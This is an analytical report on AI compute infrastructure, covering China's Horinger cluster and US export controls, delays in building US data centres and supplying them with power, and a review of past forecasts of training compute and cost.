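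Cottier and Bye took blurred fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower as signs of which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag, to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

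| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| early 2028 (projection) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

The table's dates and power figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The power figures are lower than the cooling equipment would allow because only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are in use. Between August 2026 and early 2028, electrical power doubles but computing power grows only 74 percent, because the fifth building will use the slower Ascend 950.

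Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers that figure to 5.5 percent. A 100-day run using all of Horinger at 30 percent of peak speed would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, an eighteenth of what Colossus 2 could do. Chinese software is less mature, so the true gap is probably wider.

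Colossus 2 has more computing power than Horinger both because it has about seven times as much IT power and because it gets 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, but it used the same $38 billion per gigawatt as in its American estimates, so the figure is little evidence of Chinese prices.

Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, the data-centre company VNET's site in Ulanqab and Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, is not one of them. But Epoch AI's database covers only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so it could be missing a large Chinese site.

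DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, reportedly plans a larger data centre than Horinger. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half the number Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make this year. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now. Using the full gigawatt would take around 560,000 of them, based on the power Epoch AI expects Horinger's fifth building to need.

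### Renting abroad and smuggling

Chinese labs have got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way and relied on this rented computing to train Kimi K3, the model it released in July 2026, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh summarises. Moonshot had planned to spend another $150 million on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Three-year contracts can cost $20 million per megawatt per year. At that price, $150 million would rent 7.5 MW for a year, or about 9,000 H100-equivalents.

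The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. That equals about 760 H100s, or four racks of B200s. Colossus 2 has over 1,900 times as much. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between sites.

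Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this had never happened before with a BIS rule. Moonshot has dropped its Indonesian deal, but other labs could still try to rent through companies that hide who the customer is.

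Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would provide about 1.7 times Horinger's present computing power. Smugglers have to spread chips among many buyers and can't easily supply a cluster that needs tens of thousands of matching chips with manufacturer support. American enforcement tightened in late 2025, and Parekh reports that renting then became more popular than smuggling.

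### Licences for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large sites, but chips bound for either country need an American licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put most of the world under a tiered system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it while restoring the earlier licence requirements for the Gulf.

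Export licences so far cover only a small part of the computing capacity planned in the Gulf. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, including 1 GW for a project called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. A gigawatt can power about half a million such GPUs, so each authorisation covers roughly 70 MW, or a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. American companies operating there also need licences. In September 2025 Microsoft obtained licences for GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

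Building a frontier training cluster is less certain in the Gulf than in the United States because an export licence could arrive after the building is finished, when the owner is already paying interest. The five largest sites are all in the United States, although companies also have other reasons to build there, including American customers, existing campuses and power contracts.

The new rule could also steer some data centre construction towards Asia and Brazil. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies if the supplier reports the sale. A qualifying American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia with less delay than a local rival.

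Even with a chip licence, a lab may be unable to serve foreign customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). A similar order could cut off the revenue that pays for a site abroad.

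### Whether the controls slow China down

Critics argue that the controls created the industry they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chipmakers and open-model developers strengthening each other, because developers who can't count on Nvidia adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and that the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called a shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, though Nvidia also loses sales when customers switch.

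Huawei's output has roughly tripled in two years, but that growth supports the critics less than it seems to. Much of it used TSMC dies and Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, so it overstates what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation. DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 Huawei chips to answer users and has no current plans to train on them.

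Much of the disagreement over export controls comes from treating several controls as one. Banning sales of Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers it might otherwise lose, while restrictions on lithography machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so extra demand does little to raise its output before 2028. The extra demand matters more for the 2030s, because profits and a larger group of Ascend programmers take years to have an effect.

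Beijing's conduct suggests that it cares about that longer period. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and China is forgoing them during a shortage to protect its own chipmakers. This weakens the argument that selling more American chips would keep China dependent on them, since Beijing can refuse to let them in. It also means that American controls are not the only reason Chinese clusters are small.

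Chinese models have stayed only about three to six months behind the best American ones, partly because Chinese labs have rented Nvidia chips and used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the controls have achieved little. In October 2026 DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap could widen to nine months if American labs blocked distillation completely, according to Parekh. That estimate came before the new limits on renting chips, so a lab that loses both rented chips and distillation could fall more than nine months behind.

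## How much announced capacity is built on time

A company with money and chips still needs a finished building with electricity. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest sites roughly tripled their combined IT power between the end of 2025 and the end of November 2026, but none reached a gigawatt of facility power as early as Epoch had forecast, and two still haven't. Delays are more common among projects that exist mainly as announcements.

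### What a site needs before it can run

To build a data center, a developer has to secure land, permits and power, order electrical equipment and hire skilled workers. The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) treats a project as past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power and approved permits.

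Some of these steps overlap. MEED reports that permitting, powering and building an AI data centre typically takes two to three years, though Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years from buying the land.

| Requirement | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas |
| Large, efficient gas turbines (combined-cycle) | up to 7 years |
| Smaller turbines based on jet engines | delivery in 2028–2030 for orders placed in 2025 |
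| Transformers and switchgear | over 1 year for most types |
| Construction | 12–18 months |
| Fitting out a building once it has a roof | about 5 months |

The figures for the grid, transformers and switchgear come from Knuhtsen and colleagues. The wait for combined-cycle turbines comes from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The delivery dates for smaller turbines come from Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, and the construction time comes from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The last row is a rule of thumb that Epoch AI uses to estimate when a building starts running.

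A shortage of one part can delay a whole substation, and suppliers quote three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated connector inside large transformers. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main electrical equipment three to four years ahead, and a new factory can take two to three years to open. Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, usually 10–15 percent for on-site power equipment. As with memory chips, paying in advance helps the richest companies get equipment sooner but does little to increase supply before 2028.

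Spending more also does not quickly solve the labour shortage. Builders lack electricians and pipe fitters, and nearly one in five American electricians is 55 or older, according to MEED. Some developers now order prefabricated sections from factories, which reduces the skilled work needed on site.

### Why companies build their own gas plants

Companies generate power on site mainly to avoid waiting for the grid. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's largest utility temporarily stopped taking requests. Cleanview reports that Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, got a permit for a 360 MW gas plant in Texas six days after applying. Crusoe then bought turbines based on jet engines because larger combined-cycle turbines could take seven years to arrive.

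The first two Abilene buildings opened 12 months after their walls started going up, faster than any others Cleanview has measured. But problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and later buildings fell behind schedule.

On-site power is also expensive. An empty data centre building with a grid connection costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive put the company's cost, including gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt. The extra $8–10 billion is about what a gigawatt of computing earns in rent over five months to a year, at the prices AI labs and cloud companies pay on five-year contracts. A company can therefore justify the expense if on-site power saves several years of waiting.

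Generating power on site replaces the wait for a grid connection with waits for turbines, an air-pollution permit and often a gas pipeline. Finished buildings can sit idle as a result, as at Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio. Epoch AI used infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 to identify which tents there were running. In one group of six, four had warm roof vents, and the power plant beside them was using 69 percent of its turbine capacity. Another 12 tents to the north looked complete but had no power. Six were due to start in November, when a second gas plant was due to open, and the other six may have to wait for a third plant until 2028.

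Cleanview concludes from Abilene's delays that the first gigawatt data centre ran on grid power, not jet engines. That is true of New Carlisle, but Amazon started building there a year before SpaceXAI started Colossus 2. New Carlisle took about 25 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power. Colossus 2, which gets much of its power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, took less than 16 months. SpaceXAI also saved time by starting with an existing building and buying a former power plant site, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gas.

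Latitude Media reports that only 3 percent of the data centres due in 2026 planned to use on-site power alone, while more than half planned to use the grid. Many of the largest campuses combine grid and on-site power.

### How Oracle's New Mexico campus fell behind

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. Its developer, STACK Infrastructure, originally planned to start construction in late 2025 and open it in late 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues used state and federal filings to trace what went wrong.

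The air permits caused the first delay. In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas plants on the campus. Each was expected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter permit. New Mexico's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, it ordered a public hearing in March 2026 and moved its decision from April to July.

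Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on 27 April and proposed fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. The cells produce electricity from gas without burning it and would emit only about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That made the air permit easier to get, but the campus still needed a new gas pipeline.

Under a contract signed in September 2025, the pipeline was to open on 15 August 2026. The pipeline company, Transwestern, applied for fast federal approval in January, but in March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. Transwestern did not resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed. On 15 May the commission opened a full review and asked for a route that avoided state land. Transwestern replied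 that no workable one existed.

The pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, equivalent to about 4.9 GW of thermal power. Fuel cells that turned half of that into electricity would produce 2.4 GW, almost exactly the 2.45 GW planned for the campus. Without the pipeline, Oracle would need another source for nearly all of the campus's power.

On 10 June Oracle told investors that it expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect first power until 2029, more than two years after the original date. In November, Epoch AI still projected that the campus would reach its full 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028. The documented delays came from problems with permits and land rights that more money could not have solved quickly.

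### The dispute over how many sites are late

Three groups warned in early 2026 that many data centres would not be finished on time. The energy research firm Sightline Climate published its estimate in February (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). In April, SynMax, which tracks construction from satellite pictures, produced an analysis for the Financial Times (summarised by Tom's Hardware), and the Oxford Smith School and Marex published theirs. SemiAnalysis replied in June that its forecast had barely changed.

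| Group | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 140 projects worldwide due in 2026, totalling 16 GW | 30–50% of projects would be delayed |
| SynMax | American sites due in 2026 | about 40% would be over three months late |
| Oxford and Marex | planned AI data centres | 35–50% behind schedule |
| SemiAnalysis | hyperscalers' own North American sites | forecast for the end of 2026 moved about 1% in six months |

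These results are largely compatible because they measure different things. The first three compare projects with their announced dates. SemiAnalysis compares its latest forecast with its earlier one, which had already moved most speculative projects to 2028 or later. If a developer misses a date that SemiAnalysis never believed, SemiAnalysis's forecast doesn't change.

The results also depend on which projects are counted. SemiAnalysis's 1 percent figure covers only sites that hyperscalers build themselves, which leaves out most of Stargate. Its forecast for sites that other developers build and rent out moved by less than 5 percent. Sightline tracks large announced projects, and a quarter of those due in 2026 had no disclosed power source.

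Much of the alarm came from Sightline's estimate, reported by Bloomberg, that about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Other outlets then wrote that half of American data centres faced delay or cancellation. But Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations in its whole database, according to Latitude Media, so it was mainly describing delays.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's figure for capacity under construction is also far too low, since the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW. They add that some trackers take announcements at face value. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus with only 50 MW due in 2026, yet some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW for that year. Another company announced a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of construction.

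Even Sightline's forecast implied rapid growth. If the delayed projects were of average size, 8–11 GW would still open worldwide in 2026, compared with the nearly 6 GW that Axios reports for 2025, which was a record. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, Sightline found that 26 percent were late. That figure is firmer than its estimate for 2026 because Sightline counted after the year had ended.

MEED cites a higher figure from the data company GlobalData, which found that 90 percent of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not started construction by June 2026. Many of those projects were not late, since a data centre usually takes two to three years from permits to opening. Another 149 projects, announced in 2023, had not started either, which is a better sign of trouble.

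All the forecasters have reasons to favour their own conclusions. SemiAnalysis and SynMax sell construction data, so both benefit if customers distrust public estimates. Marex, which funds the Oxford research, serves commodity traders. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy denied that their Texas sites were late, but they need to reassure investors and lenders.

Some evidence suggests that SemiAnalysis can spot delays. It warned that Core Scientific would miss its target of delivering 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's data, one of the main sites, in Denton, Texas, had only 67 MW running then and reached 262 MW in July 2026. SemiAnalysis also claims to have correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW by the end of 2026. It made that claim in June, before the outcome was known, so its prediction had only matched CoreWeave's own target.

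By the second half of the year, the two sides had moved closer together. In *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*, SynMax accepts that projects already under construction are advancing on schedule and finds that most delays come before developers clear the land. It still expects 24 to 33 percent less new American capacity in 2026 than the 21 GW it attributes to SemiAnalysis. About 2 GW of that 21 GW was on uncleared land, and several more gigawatts would have to open faster than similar projects usually do.

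A full count for 2026 is not yet available, but the dispute has narrowed to whether the United States will open about 15 GW or about 21 GW. Either would be far more than Sightline counted worldwide in 2025.

New developers seem to have the most trouble. DataOne, which had never built an American data centre, promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025. It had delivered about 25 MW by then and reached 50 MW in January or February 2026. DataOne had planned on four months for the first 50 MW. It took 10 or 11, which SemiAnalysis still considers fast.

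### Speculative requests in Texas

Requests for grid connections overstate future construction even more than announcements do. By April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers. The highest demand Texas has ever recorded is about 85 GW.

SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of these requests, or about 76 percent, as "phantom" data centres that it doesn't expect anyone to build. Data centres account for about 357 GW of the queue, a little over 87 percent, and the phantom share of that 357 GW is also about 87 percent. The other 46 GW or so of data centre requests would still equal more than half of the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis keeps much of its method private, so outsiders can't check how it sorts real projects from phantom ones.

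Developers often can't tell which site will get power and permits first, so they file requests for several at once and build where they succeed. The same planned data centre can therefore appear more than once in one utility's queue, or in the queues of several utilities.

Texas has tried to discourage speculative requests for power with Senate Bill 6. Applicants must show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their power during shortages. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that these requests then slowed. The fee is tiny compared with the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt site, so the other two conditions probably matter more to serious developers.

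SemiAnalysis counted more than 500 GW of large power requests across the United States in December 2025 and more than 1,000 GW six months later. Electricity forecasts that treat such requests as likely demand will therefore be much too high.

### Epoch AI's forecasts for the first gigawatt sites

In November 2025 Epoch AI named five sites it expected to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The next table compares those forecasts with its later estimates. Facility power is IT power multiplied by Epoch's usual factor, which is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other sites. It is shown as a range where a site mixes types of building or another company built it.

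| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Date reached | IT power then (MW) | Facility power then (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | by 23 March | 910 | about 1,090 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | by 15 June | 946 | about 1,320 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | not reached | 636 (latest) | 760–890 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not reached | 676 (latest) | 810–950 |
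| Abilene | July 2026 | about 1 November | 824 | about 1,150 |

Three of the five sites passed 1 GW before December, about two to four months later than forecast. Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have also passed 1 GW of IT power. New Carlisle did so around 19 October, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 did so between mid-June (946 MW) and late November (1,246 MW).

The two misses have different causes. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists no expansion beyond 636 MW of IT power, so the forecast overestimated the site's size. Epoch had called it borderline.

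In April 2026, Epoch stopped counting five ordinary data centres and a tent as part of Prometheus, after an industry expert explained that they didn't hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. This cut the site's planned total by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would need around 175 MW of IT power at the current ratio of power to computing. Adding that back would bring the site to about 1 GW of facility power at the end of November. Even under the old definition, Prometheus would have been about six months late, partly because its tents were waiting for gas power.

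This test relies on Epoch's own estimates of when buildings started running, some of which are uncertain. For example, Epoch dated New Carlisle's latest buildings mainly by when their roofs were finished. But Cleanview's separate analysis of satellite images also found that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March.

Company statements provide a better check, and at Abilene they showed that Epoch had been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) initially put the site at 0.6 GW of facility power on 17 April. Five days later an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running, and Epoch halved its estimate to 0.3 GW. It also moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the other two, so Epoch's November date is still an estimate.

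Satellite pictures can show roofs, cooling equipment and power plants, but not the chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining the pictures with permits and company statements, since none of these is reliable alone.

Epoch was better at predicting the size of the leading site. It expected Colossus 2 to have the most computing power of any site in 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By late November the site had 1.475 million, about 5 percent more. Adding about three months to Epoch's predicted dates for sites well under construction would have made them more accurate, but three sites are too few to establish a reliable correction.

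### Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion

Epoch expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin campus to open in March 2026, and now dates the first 369 MW of IT power to mid-April. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April that the site was going live ahead of schedule. But The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not clarified whether any computing was running there. Oladimeji (2026) reports that the company confirmed the first data centre was operational on 23 June. The first phase therefore opened up to three months later than Epoch forecast, even if it was early by Microsoft's own schedule.

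The rest of the campus has slipped further. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the full campus to be operational by September 2027. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months later.

Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, is still under construction. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast its first phase for January 2028 and gave no completion date. In September 2026, Epoch still expected about 1,676 MW of IT power there in January 2028. Epoch's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November, projects 2,064 MW in the last quarter of 2029.

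The later date may reflect the project's growth rather than slower construction. Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes an expansion to 5 GW of IT capacity. The first phase's opening date will test Epoch's forecast better, because later additions don't affect that date.

The largest existing sites should also keep growing. Epoch AI projected in August that a third building would bring Colossus 2 to 1,531 MW of IT power in February 2027. Amazon's next buildings at New Carlisle should bring that site to 1,925 MW in March 2028, if they take as long to build as the earlier ones did.

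### Stargate's American sites

In April 2026 Epoch AI found signs of construction at all seven of OpenAI's American Stargate sites. The table gives the facility power planned for each site.

| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Expected completion | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2026 | six of eight buildings delivered by September, the rest probably in November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q4 2028 | roof going onto the first building in April |
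| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2028 | foundations under way in February, pipeline delayed |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q4 2028 | frame and part of the roof of one building in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q4 2028 | foundations under way in February |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2028 | foundations under way in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | unknown | some land cleared by February |

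Together the seven sites would have more than 9 GW. If Abilene's last two buildings opened in November, as Epoch estimates, about 12 percent of that capacity was running by the end of the month.

OpenAI and its partners said in April that the Texas sites were on schedule, while SynMax thought the first Shackelford building was more likely to open in 2027 than in late 2026. They may disagree partly because they define "finished" differently. The developer, Vantage, promised to hand over the building in late 2026, but the tenant must then install and test the computers. Epoch AI allows six months for that, so a building handed over on time might not be fully operational until mid-2027.

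The companies may also have been measuring progress against revised dates. MEED reports that in December 2025 Oracle moved the dates for several of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028, so a site could be on its new schedule and still be a year behind the original one.

Construction at Abilene continued after OpenAI decided not to expand the site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. Microsoft agreed to take an adjacent 900 MW site from Crusoe instead, which suggests that developers can still find tenants for well-placed sites when one company changes its plans.

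Five of the other six sites, which total 8.1 GW, are due for completion in the last quarter of 2028. Their first buildings should open earlier, but a delay as long as Abilene's would push the last ones into 2029.

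## How forecasts of training compute compare with what happened

Forecasters have been predicting the size and cost of AI training runs since 2018. Extending OpenAI's first published trend to 2026 would have overestimated the compute used in that year's largest run by a factor of about 600. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament erred in the other direction on cost, expecting runs to cost about a third of what companies soon paid. The most accurate forecasts assumed that training compute would grow three to four times a year.

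### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly means comparing it with the actual value of the same quantity on the same date. Chips per cluster, power per site, operations per training run and cost per run have grown at different rates, so a forecast of one can't be checked against another.

The size of the error is the factor between the forecast and the outcome. The yearly growth of the trend converts that factor into time:

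months = 12 × ln(factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Suppose a forecaster expected the largest cluster to draw 0.3 GW in June 2025, on a trend of 3.2 times a year, and it drew 0.15 GW, half the forecast. On that trend, power doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.2 ≈ 7.2 months, so the largest cluster was about seven months behind the forecast.

Catching up could take longer than that. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, so at that pace the 0.3 GW cluster would arrive ten months late. The same proportional error amounts to fewer months on a steep trend than on a flat one, so the error needs to be given as a factor as well as in months.

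### How large the largest run is

Labs rarely publish their training compute, so the outcomes are estimates too. The table lists some of the largest known runs since 2020.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | almost 10^27 |

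The first four figures come from Epoch AI. The last comes from Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), which reports on a New York Times graphic that also used Epoch's estimates. By these figures, record training compute grew 3.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to Astra, but only 3.1-fold a year from GPT-4 to Astra.

The number of chips is a rough check on the Astra figure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The GPUs were Nvidia Blackwells, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s. At 30 percent of peak 8-bit speed, they would perform 10^27 operations in 78 days. Sixty days at 20 percent would give 5 × 10^26 operations, and 120 days at 40 percent would give 2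 × 10^27.

The estimate of training compute could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. When compute grows 3.2 times a year, a factor of two is about seven months of growth, so a forecast that appears a few months early or late may have been right.

Another lab may also have completed a larger run without announcing it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an internet forum post, guesses that the largest models of 2026 used 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the most likely example.

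### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's 2018 blog post "AI and Compute" measured how fast the compute used in the largest training runs had grown since 2012. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the post's estimate as a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The post described past growth, so any forecasting error came from people who extrapolated the trend.

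Extending the trend gives far too high a forecast, even when starting as late as GPT-3 in May 2020. Growth at that rate would lead to a run of about 6 × 10^29 operations by September 2026, roughly 600 times the estimate for Astra. Such a run would occupy nearly 80 sites the size of Colossus 2 for 100 days, and the sites would cost more than $3.5 trillion.

Later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months. With that doubling time, the same calculation gives 1.8 × 10^27, less than twice the estimate for Astra. A few months' difference in the doubling time changes the 2026 forecast more than 300-fold.

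The fast growth slowed at about the time OpenAI published the trend. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis found that, after 2018, the training compute of models that ranked in the top ten at release grew about 4.2-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9), more slowly than before. Epoch suggested, without much confidence, that early experiments had been small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 operations, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

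Epoch left two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its main estimate because they were so unusual. They used most of their compute to simulate games, which produced the data they learned from. Including them makes growth before 2018 look faster and lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold a year.

The 2018 trend did not last, even though the compute used to train OpenAI's own models has grown more than eightfold a year since GPT-1. Parekh reports that training GPT-1 in 2018 took 18 quintillion operations. Astra took about 50 million times as many. Much of that growth was catching up, because GPT-1 was far smaller than the largest AI systems of its day. Epoch found that language models didn't catch up with those systems until about 2020.

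### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, forecast when companies could afford enough computing to train an AI that would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would be $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and then double every two years until 2040. Cotra based the doubling time on estimates of what a company would pay for an entire AI project and how much of that would go to the final training run. After 2040, growth would slow until spending reached a cap of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

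Bengio and colleagues estimated the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million at the start of 2026. That is half of Cotra's central forecast of $1 billion, but above the conservative forecast of $300 million. In 2022, Cotra had already become less confident that a $1 billion run would happen by 2025.

The forecast could still be right, because Cotra expected the most expensive run to be unreleased and thought such runs might cost two to eight times as much as released ones. If a lab spent twice the public cost figure on a model that it then abandoned, the $1 billion run has already happened, but outsiders may never find out.

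Cotra was also fairly close on how fast compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions in Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update with growth that Epoch measured later. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while the forecasts assumed about 2.8-fold. The larger error was in algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result. Cotra expected about 1.3-fold a year, and the measured rate was 3-fold.

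Over five years, the error in physical compute compounds to less than fourfold and the error in algorithms to about 65-fold. Cotra had based the algorithm forecast mainly on one paper about image recognition and had called this forecast the least researched part of the model. So a forecaster can be roughly right about compute and still be decades off on what it will achieve. In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and two years later it was 2040.

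### Two forecasts from 2022

Two forecasts from 2022 predicted slower growth, for different reasons. In January, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, argued that the growth OpenAI had measured could not last because the largest training runs would become unaffordable, there would not be enough chips, and engineers would struggle to make so many chips work together.

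They were right that the old pace couldn't last, as the $3.5 trillion cost of a training run on that trend shows. Growth had already slowed before they wrote, and Lohn later found in Epoch's data that the slowdown began around 2017. But they also concluded that AI could not keep relying mainly on more computing power for progress over the next decade. So far developers have kept adding it, and Astra used about 50 times as much as GPT-4. Their case against tenfold yearly growth didn't rule out threefold or fourfold growth.

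The other forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of the superforecasters estimated how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Their median answer was $35 million.

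According to Hadshar, the forecast was already too low in 2023, when Epoch estimated that the most expensive training run had cost more than the forecast amount. In mid-2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of models then in use at about $100 million. The forecasting question also covered unreleased models, so the true figure for 2024 was probably higher.

The superforecasters did worse on longer-term forecasts. Their median answers for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. The industry passed that level by the start of 2026.

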